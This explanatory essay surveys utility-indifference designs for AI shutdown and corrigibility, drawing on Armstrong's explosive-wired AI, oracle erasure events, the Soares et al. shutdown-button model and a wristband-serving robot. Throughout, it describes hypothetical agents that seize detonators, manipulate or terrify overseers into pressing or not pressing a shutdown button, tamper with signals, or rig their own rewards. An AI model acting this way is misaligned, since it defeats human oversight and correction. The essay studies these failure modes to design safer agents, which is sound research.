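# How an agent should decide when only a near-impossible event matters to it

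## Agents that care about one rare event

In AI safety research, utility indifference means changing an agent's utility function, the score by which it ranks outcomes, so that the agent gains nothing by making a chosen event more or less likely. Several designs that use this method have the side effect that the agent's actions can change its score only if something very improbable happens. The agent still has to act in a world where that almost certainly won't happen, which raises the questions of how it chooses and whether the people living alongside it would like the result.

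The idea comes from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose motives its makers do not fully understand. They want it to cooperate, but if it won't, they want to destroy it before it turns on them, so they wire it to explosives and put someone in a room with the detonator. This achieves little against a very capable AI, because an AI that plans to defect will first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong therefore wanted an AI that valued an explosion exactly as much as a successful defection. Such an AI would gain nothing by disarming the explosives, and the extra step could make its plan fail. It would most likely defect with the explosives still in place, and the person would then detonate them.

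The makers can't simply set those two values equal by hand, because they would have to know what counts as defection in the AI's own terms and how much the AI values it. If they knew that, they could make defection worthless to the AI and would not need the bomb. Armstrong instead puts a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, between the button and the bomb, which almost always lets the signal through. The makers then adjust the AI's utility so that worlds where the bomb goes off are worth, on average, the same as worlds with the same past where it fails to go off. The AI then chooses between plans only by how well they go when the bomb fails.

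Here X is the rare event that the bomb fails, and ε is its probability. (Armstrong labels this event X = 0.) An ordinary world is one in which X does not happen, and the actual world is almost certainly ordinary. The online discussion *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?* gives a numerical example with an AI called Papey, which wants only paperclips. Papey calculates as if the explosives will fail, which gives 1,002 paperclips for defecting openly and 1,001 for acting more secretly. It therefore defects openly to gain one extra paperclip, and the humans probably blow it up.

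### Why build one

The bomb is not a very convincing application, because people have other ways of stopping an AI, and an AI that ignores the explosives still has good reason to hide from those. But the trick is general, because designers can choose the rare event, and sometimes the behaviour that suits it is also the behaviour they want every day.

The clearest case is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out that such an AI might still persuade its readers to let it out, and they propose rewarding it only when nobody reads its answer. On rare occasions, which they call erasure events, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, it gives the AI a reward of zero and shuts it down before people read the answer. Here X is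 the erasure event. The AI gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, and it has a reason to be accurate, because that reward depends on accuracy. This works only if the AI cannot fool the automatic scorer.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) has a more elaborate example. An asteroid is heading for Earth and must be hit with a laser, but the only AIs available are designed to refuse to do anything with large effects. So the designers use two, Alice and Bob. Alice cares only about the unlikely case in which Bob is switched off, and in that case she wants to give the correct x-coordinate. Bob cares only about the case in which Alice is off, and wants to give the correct y-coordinate. In the case Alice cares about, the laser misses anyway without a y-coordinate, so her correct answer has little effect and her restriction permits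 it. The same reasoning applies to Bob. Since both are actually on, the laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

The worry behind the explosives is also still unresolved. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. Given a few assumptions, an agent that prefers the prospects it predicts with the button unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press it. One assumption, which some replies to Thornley reject, is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Anyone who accepts all the assumptions has a reason to want an agent with no preference either way, which is what Armstrong wanted in 2010.

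### Expected utility with a constant column

The standard account of choice under uncertainty starts from a list of acts, a list of states of the world that the agent does not control, and a number, the utility, for each combination of act and state. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker's utility is 5 in either weather. Without it, the utility is 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The theory recommends any act with the highest expected utility, which here is taking the umbrella.

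Conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition of another. The probability of A given X is usually calculated as the probability that A and X both happen, divided by the probability of X. Suppose the bomb fails one time in 1,000, and one time in 2,000 the bomb fails and the AI's defection also succeeds. Then the probability that defection succeeds, given that the bomb fails, is one half. If success is worth 20 to the AI and anything else is worth 0, defection is worth 10 to it on the supposition that the bomb fails. If the AI disarms the explosives first, that takes time and gives the humans a chance to notice. Suppose this lowers the conditional probability of success to 0.45, and so lowers the value of defection to 9.

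That fills in one column of a table. The other column comes from a simpler version of the design than Armstrong's 2010 version. The designers fix the payoff in every ordinary world at a constant C, here 4, instead of balancing averages.

| | X: the bomb fails (probability ε) | Ordinary world: the bomb works (probability 1 − ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Defect and ignore the explosives | 10 | 4 |
| Disarm the explosives, then defect | 9 | 4 |

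A constant payoff outside X means that nothing the agent does, and nothing else that happens, makes one ordinary world better for it than another. The size of the constant is irrelevant. If u(a) stands for the value of action a on the supposition of X, then

expected utility of a = ε × u(a) + (1 − ε) × C.

Subtracting the same expression for a second action b cancels the terms with C and leaves ε × (u(a) − u(b)), which is ε × 1 for the two actions in the table. With ε at one in a billion, ignoring the explosives is better by a billionth of a unit, which is enough for an agent that maximises expected utility to choose it. Making ε smaller shrinks the advantage but never reverses it, provided that ε stays above zero and the agent cannot change ε.

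Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the same point with a coin in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. An agent convinced that a coin can only land tails will bet on tails at any odds. A second agent knows the coin may land heads, but its reward is fixed at a constant whenever that happens. This agent will also bet on tails at any odds, because the bet makes no difference to it when the coin lands heads. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this "effective disbelief", meaning that the agent acts as if an event were impossible while giving it its true probability. The AI in the table effectively disbelieves in the ordinary world.

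### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

An agent that stakes everything on a one-in-a-billion chance raises a problem that only partly resembles Pascal's, and the usual remedies for Pascal's problem do not help here.

In the famous form of Pascal's wager, as reconstructed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, believing in God brings an infinite reward if God exists, and every other outcome has finite value. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so believing has the higher expected value. Pascal's mugging uses only finite stakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in the 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, where a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to kill a finite but unimaginably large number of people by magic. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the mugger has no weapon and offers a deal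 instead. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for it, and Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 happy days for the loss of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Both arguments need an enormous stake to make up for a tiny probability. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call a theory reckless if, for any sure gain and any positive probability, it prefers some sufficiently large finite prize at that probability to the sure gain. They show that someone who goes by expected value is reckless exactly when there is no upper limit on how much a prize can be worth to them. If nothing can be worth more to Bostrom's Pascal than a million happy days, the mugger's offer is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day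 to him, so he keeps his wallet.

A limit of this kind doesn't change what the agent in the table does, because its payoffs already lie between 4 and 10. Even if the gap between 10 and 9 shrank to a millionth of a unit, the agent would still ignore the explosives. The tiny probability determines its choice only because it has nothing else at stake, whereas the mugger's victim could lose a wallet. Another common answer to the mugger is to ignore very small probabilities altogether. That would make matters worse, because it would remove the only column in which the agent's actions differ.

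Pascal's own text contains a closer parallel, a simpler argument that he gives before introducing infinite rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a table in which the believer and the unbeliever both get "status quo" if God does not exist, but if God exists, the believer gets "gain all" and the unbeliever gets "misery". Belief changes the outcome only if God exists, and it is the better choice there even without infinite rewards. Pascal immediately imagines the objection that one may "wager too much". Believing requires sacrifices in this life, so the two "status quo" entries are not really equal.

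The objection also applies to this agent, and it is more serious here because Pascal could answer it with a bigger prize. Suppose that, through an oversight in the design, disarming the explosives also earns the AI a millionth of a unit in the ordinary world. Call any ordinary-world payoff that the agent's actions can change a side payoff. With ε at one in a billion, the AI expects to gain about a millionth of a unit by disarming and to lose a billionth, so it disarms. One small error in the constant column thus makes the agent give up a remote chance for a near-certain gain, the opposite of what Bostrom's Pascal does.

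### Four ways to go wrong

An agent of this kind can fail in four ways.

- Its choice is undefined: it gives X probability zero, and the value of an action on the supposition of X then has no definition.
- All its options tie, since each of them does equally well inside X.
- Trifles decide its choice, either because little separates its options inside X or because a side payoff outweighs what does.
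- It chooses firmly but disastrously for the ordinary world, where the damage costs it nothing.

Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* notes that the ratio defining conditional probability holds only "where this is defined". When X has probability zero, the ratio is zero divided by zero. Armstrong warned from the start that this could leave a choice undefined, as it would for an AI that worked out in advance that the bomb could not fail. That is one reason he preferred a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed, to an event that is uncertain only because the AI has not yet learned enough. Some decision rules still work when X has probability zero, including rules that use an ordered list of probability distributions instead of a single one.

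Ties are easier to produce than one might expect. If Papey loses nothing by getting rid of the explosives, it has no reason either to do so or to refrain. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which studies AI systems that learn what people want by observing them, finds that when a system is exactly indifferent to shutdown, the action it selects "will often be undefined". This is a tie in the sense used above, because every option has a well-defined value and the values are equal. The same paper describes an agent that accepts shutdown because avoiding the button would be slightly worse for it. If accepting shutdown were slightly worse instead, the agent would avoid the button.

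The explosives story belongs under the last heading. Armstrong's AI is supposed to make a choice that is ruinous to itself in the ordinary world, where X does not happen. Because its payoff there is constant, the AI is also indifferent to what happens to everyone else, including the person holding the detonator.

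## Acting as if the event were certain

The AI in the bomb example ignores the explosives however small ε is, as long as its actions cannot change ε. Armstrong and O'Rourke define this condition precisely. An agent's history is the sequence of its observations and actions, and its policy is its rule for choosing an action after each possible history. An event is unriggable if, from every point in every history, its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on.

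An agent can still learn about an unriggable event. Suppose the agent estimates the probability of rain tomorrow at 0.3. Reading a forecast may move that estimate to 0.8 or 0.1, but planning to read it doesn't change the estimate, and no other plan makes rain more likely either.

An agent that cannot change an event's probability may still be able to change which worlds the event happens in. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes an agent that will play white at chess if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails. Normally it is rewarded when its own side wins, but before the toss it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its own side loses. The probability that it ends up with the reward for a white win is one half either way, so that event is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.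 To prevent this, designers need an uninfluenceable event, the paper's term for one that depends only on the agent's surroundings and not on its actions. This is a stronger property than being unriggable, and the result of a quantum measurement that the agent cannot affect would have it.

### Why ε drops out

If the payoff is a constant C whenever X does not happen, the expected utility of an action a is ε × u(a) + (1 − ε) × C, where u(a) is the action's average payoff over the worlds in which X happens. If X is unriggable, ε is the same for every action, so the agent ranks its actions by u(a) alone, as it would if it were certain of X.

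Take two actions, worth 3 and 5 inside X, and let C be 4.

| | ε = 1/100 | ε = 10^-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Action worth 3 inside X | 3.99 | 4 − 10^-100 |
| Action worth 5 inside X | 4.01 | 4 + 10^-100 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 2 × 10^-100 |

The difference shrinks by 98 orders of magnitude, but the second action still ranks higher. The agent's attitude to risk doesn't change either. Suppose it could swap the sure 5 for a gamble that gives 10 inside X with some probability and 0 otherwise. In both columns, the swap is worthwhile exactly when that probability is above one half.

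The same property can be a defect in a design that does not aim for it. Thornley has proposed agents that compare only histories of the same length, so that they won't sacrifice anything to prolong a history by avoiding shutdown. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that such an agent treats a very small probability of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. When it compares long histories, it considers only cases in which it kept running, so the probability of surviving drops out, just as ε does in the formula. It could therefore put effort into preparing for a survival that will almost certainly not happen.

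### Matching worlds by their past

A constant payoff discards everything the agent wanted in the ordinary world. Armstrong's 2010 design keeps those preferences and adds a correction to them, which took two attempts to get right.

Armstrong's blog post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* recounts the first attempt, which was to raise the utility of every world where the bomb works by one fixed amount, so that these worlds are worth as much on average as the worlds where it fails. Nick Bostrom pointed out that new information can make these averages unequal. In an example from the discussion under the post, the AI has a 50% chance of having a backup copy of itself, and it minds the explosion only if it has none.

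| | Bomb fails (X) | Bomb works, original utility | Bomb works, one shift for all | Bomb works, shift by history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI has a backup | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| The AI has no backup | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The worlds where the bomb fails are worth 2 on average and those where it works are worth 1, so the fixed amount is 1. This makes the AI indifferent as long as it doesn't know whether it has a backup. If it discovers that it has none, the explosion is worth 1 to it and survival 2, so it has a reason to disarm the bomb. If it discovers that it has one, the explosion is worth 3, and it would rather be blown up.

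Armstrong solved this by comparing only worlds with the same past. Put all the worlds that share one history up to the quantum measurement into a group E. Within the group, let E0 be the worlds where X happens and the bomb fails, and E1 the worlds where it works. Let U(S) be the average utility of a set of worlds S, on the supposition that one of them is the actual world. The corrected utility v equals the original utility u everywhere except in E1, where

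v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

This gives 0 − 0 + 2 = 2 for the AI without a backup and 2 − 2 + 2 = 2 for the AI with one, as in the last column of the table.

Armstrong's Proposition 2.2 is that E0 and E1 have the same average value after the correction. The correction adds U(E0) − U(E1) to the value of every world in E1, which changes the average there from U(E1) to U(E0). It does not change the average over E0, which was already U(E0).

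Theorem 2.3 follows from this. An agent that maximises v makes the same decisions before the measurement whatever the probability that the bomb fails. Nothing the agent can observe before the measurement separates E0 from E1, because the worlds in them have identical pasts. Any new information therefore either eliminates the whole group or leaves both halves in place. A group that remains is worth

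ε U(E0) + (1 − ε) U(E0) = U(E0).

Again ε drops out, and U(E0) is what the group would be worth if the bomb were sure to fail. So if every plan leads to the measurement, then before the measurement this agent ranks its plans in the same order as an agent with the same u inside X and a constant payoff outside X.

Worlds in which the measurement never takes place keep their original utility. Armstrong worried that an AI able to rewrite itself might raise the value of defecting in those worlds. This would defeat the correction's purpose while leaving the correction itself unchanged. Applying the correction a second time changes nothing, because the averages already match. They also match over any larger collection of groups, because ε is the same in each, so designers with only a rough version of the AI's utility function could test whether the two averages still agree. But Armstrong thought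 that humans probably couldn't sort all possible worlds into groups in the first place, and that leaving the sorting to the AI was potentially dangerous.

### Effective disbelief

A blunter way to get the same behaviour is to make the AI believe that the bomb will fail. A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* suggested giving probability zero to every world where the bomb works and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. Armstrong agreed that the effect would be the same, but did not like making the AI believe something impossible. The AI would then almost certainly see the bomb work, which it had considered impossible.

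Theorem 13 of Armstrong and O'Rourke shows that two agents behave identically if X is unriggable. One maximises u and treats the ordinary world as impossible. The other has accurate beliefs and receives u inside X and a constant C outside it.

1. The disbelieving agent starts from the true probability of each complete history under a given policy. It multiplies this by the probability that X happened in that history, then divides by the total so that its new probabilities add up to 1. The total is ε, the probability of X. If S stands for the sum, over all histories, of u times the probability that the history occurs and X happens in it, the disbelieving agent values the policy at S/ε.
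2. The accurate agent receives C with probability 1 − ε and gets the rest of its expected utility from X. It values the same policy at (1 − ε)C + S, which is (1 − ε)C + ε × (S/ε).
3. Since X is unriggable, ε is the same for every policy. The accurate agent's valuation is therefore the disbelieving agent's valuation times a positive constant, plus another constant, and the same policy comes out on top for both.

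The third step would fail if some policy could change ε, and the first step would divide zero by zero if ε were zero. Otherwise, the argument applies again after each new observation, with ε updated, so the two agents keep acting the same way as long as X remains possible.

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the theorem to a robot that works at a concert. At the door, it is supposed to give wristbands only to adults. Later, at the bar, it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing a wristband. Half the visitors are adults, and the robot can tell from looks whether a visitor is an adult two times in three. A human checks one visitor in a hundred, corrects any wrong wristband and deducts a point from the robot for the mistake. The robot can also ask a visitor for identification, but it loses a point each time. If it maximizes its total reward, it gives everyone a wristband, because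 that earns it 0.99 points per visitor, against about 0.50 for going by looks.

The designers then set the robot's reward to zero whenever the human doesn't check, so X is the event that the human checks. When this happens, the human takes wristbands away from minors before the robot reaches the bar and gives them to any adults the robot has refused. The robot therefore earns the point for a drink whenever the visitor is an adult, and its decision at the door affects only whether it is fined for a mistake. For a visitor who looks adult, giving a wristband is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point and refusing one is worth 2/3 − 2/3 = 0. For a visitor who looks too young, giving one is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 and refusing is again worth 0. So the robot decides by appearance for every visitor, including the 99 in 100 whom nobody checks. It still serves some minors, since a third of the visitors who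 look adult are minors, but it no longer has an incentive to.

Constant payoffs are the extreme case of a more general exchange between utilities and probabilities, which Armstrong sets out in the blog post *Utility vs Probability*. For any two actions,

difference in expected utility = ε × (difference inside X) + (1 − ε) × (difference outside X).

Designers can make the agent act as if the odds of X were twice as high by doubling its utilities for outcomes where X happens, without changing its beliefs. Halving its utilities for outcomes where X doesn't happen has the same effect, and setting those utilities to zero makes it act as if X were certain. This works only if the agent cannot affect the probability of X.

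If the two methods produce identical behaviour, it is unclear why changing utilities should be safer than changing beliefs. One commenter on the post repeatedly asked Armstrong for a single case in which they differ. Armstrong admitted that this proposal felt safer because every proposal for false beliefs had seemed to fail. He later added that changing one probability means adjusting many related ones to keep them consistent. The commenter replied that multiplying the probability of every world in X by the same factor already keeps them consistent. Theorem 13 supports the commenter about behaviour while X is still possible. The methods differ once the ordinary outcome arrives, because the accurate agent expected it but the disbelieving agent gave it probability zero.

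Another of Armstrong's posts, *JFK was not assassinated*, describes what such an agent might do next. The agent in this post assigns probability zero to President Kennedy's assassination. If it had been in charge of security in Dallas, it would have sent the Secret Service home. After the shooting, it would conclude that the films were fake, the witnesses were deluded and a huge conspiracy was responsible. If it investigated thoroughly enough, it would find no trace of a conspiracy. It might then settle on a miracle, such as the gunman missing and the president's head exploding at that moment from natural causes. By then its predictions about the future would be nearly normal. The designers wanted the false belief only for its effect on the agent's behaviour, but the belief would end up having almost no such effect, after distorting the agent's view of much else along the way.

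### False thermodynamic miracles

In 2015 Armstrong proposed a setup, called "false thermodynamic miracles", for making an AI act as if almost any chosen thing were true. A signal travels along a wire through a noisy gas. It nearly always arrives intact, but in extremely rare cases the random motion of the molecules erases it and writes another signal in its place. This overwriting is X. The AI's payoff is u if X happens and a constant C if it doesn't. The setup assumes that the AI cannot cause X or make it more likely.

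Suppose the signal is meant to switch on a second AI, which starts only if it receives one particular code of 100 binary digits and otherwise erases itself. The designers send the correct code, and both they and the first AI expect the second AI to start. But if X occurs, the wire delivers 100 random digits, which match the code with probability 2^-100. The first AI's actions affect its payoff only if X occurs, so it plans as if the second AI will almost certainly never start.

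The formula is the same as for a bomb with a constant payoff, but X serves a different purpose here. With the bomb, X was the detonator's failure, and the designers wanted the AI to disregard the working detonator. Here X is the overwriting, which the designers chose only because of what the AI should expect once it has happened. They can change that expectation by changing what is at the far end of the wire.

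The randomness matters because X should change what the AI expects to happen later but not what it thinks has already happened. If the signal could go astray only when somebody cut the wire, an AI planning for X would also plan for a saboteur. *JFK was not assassinated* gives this reason for using noisy wires, quantum events and chaotic processes. A truly random disturbance can follow any past, so the AI needs no special explanation for it. The disturbance only has to be unpredictable to the AI, not fundamentally random. An AI that could predict the noise better than its designers expected would again draw conclusions about the past.

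### When the event does not happen

An agent with a constant payoff and an agent with Armstrong's correction make the same choices before X is settled, but they have very different motives after the ordinary outcome occurs. Suppose the bomb has worked but a backup copy of the AI survives. Under the original utility, the outcome is worth 7 if the copy makes paperclips and 2 if it does nothing. The same history would have been worth 10 if the bomb had failed.

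With a constant payoff of 4, both options are worth 4. The copy then has nothing to pursue and no reason to stay inactive, unless it allows for some remaining chance that X happened, as when noise replaces a signal with an identical one. Designers can shut the system down once it has nothing to pursue, as they do with an AI that only answers questions. A robot that has to keep working would need another goal.

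With Armstrong's correction, U(E1) is 7, because the copy will make the paperclips, and U(E0) is 10. The correction adds 3 to both options, making them worth 10 and 5. The gap is still 5, so the copy prefers making paperclips as strongly as before. The correction only removes the AI's earlier interest in whether the bomb would go off. It is also harder to implement than a constant, which designers can set without knowing the AI's probability estimates. They can't set the correction from outside, because U(E0) and U(E1) are averages that depend on those estimates.

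Armstrong and O'Rourke use the same idea to move an agent from one job to another. When the agent switches, its reward is adjusted once, by adding what it could have expected from the old reward and subtracting what it now expects from the new one. The concert robot would work at the door for its door reward and then switch to its bar reward. Each extra wristband would earn it a point at the bar, but the adjustment subtracts that point in advance, so the robot has no reason to hand out too many. Once it is at the bar, the adjustment is in the past and doesn't affect how keenly it serves drinks. The weakness is that the robot would neither gain nor lose by deleting the adjustment from its own program, so it has no reason to keep it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest cancelling slightly less than the whole of the new reward, which they expect to make the arrangement more stable.

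Hudson compensates an agent in a similar way without relying on a rare event. The agent may refuse any shutdown or change of goal without penalty. Its reward for an action is the value it predicts for taking that action and refusing, whether or not it actually refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts. The agent cares only about its immediate reward. In one of Hudson's examples, an agent must cross a grid to reach a target, passing a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button off to one side disables such requests. Going to the button takes time, and the agent could refuse a request without penalty, so the direct route has the higher predicted value. If a request comes, the bonus makes accepting it more rewarding than refusing. But if blocking the request took no time and had no other downside, Hudson's reward would give the agent no reason not to block it.

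## When the agent can influence the event

An agent cannot influence a quantum measurement, but it may well be able to influence whether people press a shutdown button. It can talk them out of it, block their way to the button, or behave so badly that they press it sooner. The probability of the event then depends on the agent's actions, so the argument that ε drops out no longer applies.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem in a model with two decisions. The agent takes a first action, a, then observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, perhaps along with other facts, and takes a second action. The programmers have written a utility function, u, that describes the agent's normal task, but they suspect that it contains mistakes. They have also written a second function, s, that rewards a safe shutdown. They want to combine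 them into one utility function that meets five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no reason to prevent a press, and no reason to cause one. Any new agents it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, the agent should pursue u.

Here, the event that the button stays unpressed takes the place of X, because u counts only then. This event need not be rare at first, but the agent may be able to make it rare and sometimes has a reason to.

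### A fixed payoff for shutting down

The simplest combination pays the agent u if the button stays unpressed and a constant C for shutting down after a press. If p(a) is the probability that the button stays unpressed after action a, and u(a) is the average of u in that case, the action is worth

p(a) × u(a) + (1 − p(a)) × C.

This is the constant-payoff formula again, except that the probability now depends on the action. Suppose the agent can work normally or give up one unit of u to change the programmers' minds in either direction.

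| | p(a) | u(a) | Value if C = 4 | Value if C = 10 | Value if C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| Talk the programmers out of pressing | 0.9 | 9 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Provoke the programmers into pressing | 0.1 | 9 | 4.5 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

When C is 4, the agent tries to prevent the button from being pressed, and when C is 20, it tries to get itself shut down. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that if an action is otherwise bad for the agent but makes a press less likely, a low enough C makes the action worthwhile. A high enough C does the same for an action that makes a press more likely. An agent that wants to be shut down may be the more dangerous of the two, because people press a shutdown button when an AI does something terrible. If the agent cannot reach the button itself, it might do something terrible to make them press it.

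In the table, any C between 7.75 and 10.25 keeps the agent at work. The less the agent loses by manipulating the event, the closer C has to be to 10, the payoff it can get by working. But that payoff changes over time. If the agent wins a lottery, working becomes worth more than C, and the agent has a reason to guard against shutdown. *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, an online discussion of material published alongside a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes the opposite case, in which the agent suffers a setback and presses the button to collect the better payoff.

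### Compensation that depends on the action

Soares and colleagues therefore replace the constant with a correction that depends on what the agent has done, a variation on Armstrong's method. The combined utility U is

- u, if the button stays unpressed;
- s + f(a), if someone presses it.

The correction is

f(a) = E[u | unpressed; a] − E[s | pressed; a],

where E[u | unpressed; a] means the average of u over the worlds where the agent takes action a and the button stays unpressed. The first term pays the agent what it could have expected without the press. The second takes away what it expects to get from shutting down.

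Calculating f(a) isn't circular, even though f(a) depends on what the agent will do after a press. f(a) is the same whichever second action the agent chooses, so after a press the agent can only improve its score by improving s. It therefore shuts down, and the programmers can calculate f(a) on that basis.

The value of the first action follows in two steps:

E[U; a] = p(a) × E[u | unpressed; a] + (1 − p(a)) × (E[s | pressed; a] + f(a))

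= p(a) × E[u | unpressed; a] + (1 − p(a)) × E[u | unpressed; a]

= E[u | unpressed; a].

The probability p(a) drops out again, even though the agent can change it this time. In the table above, the three actions are now worth 10, 9 and 9, so the agent works normally. It won't give up any u to make a press more or less likely.

The agent still cares about which worlds the button is pressed in. The correction gives it the average of u over the unpressed worlds, and the agent can raise that average by making sure somebody presses the button in the worlds where u is low.

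### The infinite improbability drive

Soares and colleagues give an example with a coin. Under u, the agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, the coin and the button are independent, so watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so building the arm is worth 10. The coin still lands tails half the time, but the correction then gives the agent as much as if the coin had landed heads.

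The same trick works at much longer odds. Suppose ordinary work is worth 1 to the agent. A lottery ticket has a 10^-8 chance of winning a prize worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. The agent can buy a ticket and build a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins.

| | Chance of winning | Chance of winning if the button stays unpressed | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | none | none | 1 |
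| Ticket without the device | 10^-8 | 10^-8 | 0.000001 |
| Ticket with the device | 10^-8 | 1 | 100 |

Winning the prize contributes only a millionth of a unit to the 100 in the last row. The rest is compensation for being shut down when the ticket loses. So the agent gives up its work, buys the ticket, almost certainly loses, and shuts down. Yudkowsky calls such a plan an infinite improbability drive, after a spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's novels, because the agent calculates as if it could make arbitrarily unlikely things happen.

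An agent that cannot reach its own button is worse than one that wastes its time on lottery tickets, which is only useless. It can get people to press the button by committing itself to do something destructive after every piece of bad luck. In *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, the agent terrifies its user whenever it has a setback. Such an agent also has an incentive to remove anything that would lead to a press after good news. If the programmers tend to shut it down when things are going suspiciously well, as measured by u, it has a reason to change the programmers.

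Making the agent act as if a press had a fixed probability does not help. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that treats the chance of a press as 10% whatever it does. Such an agent values a plan at 0.1 times what it gets after a press, plus 0.9 times E[u | unpressed; a]. It can commit to getting the button pressed if the laws of physics forbid perpetual motion. Perpetual motion is then possible whenever the button stays unpressed, which the agent still treats as 90% likely, so it plans as if perpetual motion were about 90% likely.

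Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what an agent could expect on learning that it had taken that action. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". In the lottery plan, the device makes an unpressed button very good news about the ticket but has no effect on the draw. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different kind of supposition might remove the problem. The agent would ask what would happen if something held the button in place and left everything else as it was, instead of looking only at worlds where the button stays unpressed. The ticket would then win with its usual probability of 10^-8, whether or not the agent had built the device.

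### Putting the random event back

Armstrong's original design has a protection that the *Corrigibility* version lacks, the random event between the button and the shutdown. Let X again be the rare event that the signal fails, with probability ε. The utility can then be

- u, if the button stays unpressed or the signal fails;
- s − E[s | pressed, signal arrives; a] + E[u | pressed, X; a], if someone presses the button and the signal arrives.

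The s terms cancel on average, as before, so the first action is worth

p(a) × E[u | unpressed; a] + (1 − p(a)) × E[u | pressed, X; a].

The compensation for a shutdown is now based on worlds where someone pressed the button but the signal failed, rather than worlds where nobody pressed it. With the lottery device in place, the button is pressed only if the ticket has lost. Noise in the wire is independent of the lottery, so the ticket has also lost in those worlds, and the compensation is zero. The plan is worth 10^-8 × 100, or a millionth of a unit, so the agent goes to work instead.

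This holds for any plan if X is independent of everything else the agent can observe or affect. The formula then gives every other fact its true probability, including the result of the lottery and whether anyone presses the button. The agent's only error is to plan as if a press would never get through. That could lead it to make a ruinous bet about the signal, but it wouldn't lead it to plan as if it could influence the lottery.

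If the agent can tamper with the signal, it can use a new version of the plan. It first makes sure that someone will press the button. It then builds a device that lets the signal through if the ticket loses and blocks it if the ticket wins. The ticket has won in every world where someone presses the button and the signal fails, so the plan is worth 100 again.

Even crude tampering can be enough. Suppose the agent cannot make the signal more reliable, but can cut the wire if the ticket wins. The signal then fails either because the ticket won, with probability 10^-8, or because of ordinary noise, with probability of about ε. The plan is worth roughly

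100 × 10^-8 / (10^-8 + ε).

This is a thousandth of a unit if ε is one in a thousand, and about 91 units if ε is one in a billion. The plan is worth more than ordinary work once ε falls below about one in a million. Designers might want X to be as rare as possible so that shutdowns almost always succeed, but a rarer X also makes it easier for a slight influence to outweigh the noise.

As in the chess example, X has to be uninfluenceable, not just unriggable. If ε were 10^-8, the agent could replace the noise with the lottery result, so that the signal failed exactly when the ticket won. The probability of X would stay the same, but the ticket would win whenever X occurred. Designers would therefore have to define X as the outcome of the quantum measurement itself rather than as "the signal fails", which an agent could influence by cutting a wire.

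### Two repairs for the wristband robot

The concert robot hands out the wristbands that its own reward at the bar depends on, which is simpler than what the lottery agent does. Armstrong and O'Rourke also deduct a point whenever it serves a drink to someone without a wristband.

If the robot goes by looks, it earns 149/300 of a point per visitor, which is 1/2 from drinks minus 1/300 in fines. If it gives everyone a wristband, it earns 99/100 of a point per visitor, because the human catches only one visitor in 200, and the robot loses a point for that visitor instead of earning one.

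Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's repairs make the reward for drinks depend on something the robot cannot change. With the policy counterfactual, the reward depends on whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had followed some default policy. To work this out, the robot finds the probability of a wristband under the default policy for each situation it might have started in, then averages these probabilities, weighting each by how likely it now thinks that situation was.

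Suppose the default policy is to ask every visitor for identification. An adult would then get a wristband and a minor wouldn't, so the average is the probability that the visitor is an adult. The robot can't change a visitor's age, so it gives wristbands to the visitors who look adult, since that leads to the fewest fines, and serves drinks to those it believes are adults. It never has to follow the default policy, which would earn −1 per visitor on average.

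The drawback is that the wristband no longer controls what the robot does. If a human takes a wristband away, the robot treats this only as evidence about the visitor's age. Suppose a manager takes one from an adult who is already drunk. That adult would have had a wristband under the default policy, so the robot still expects a point for serving another drink.

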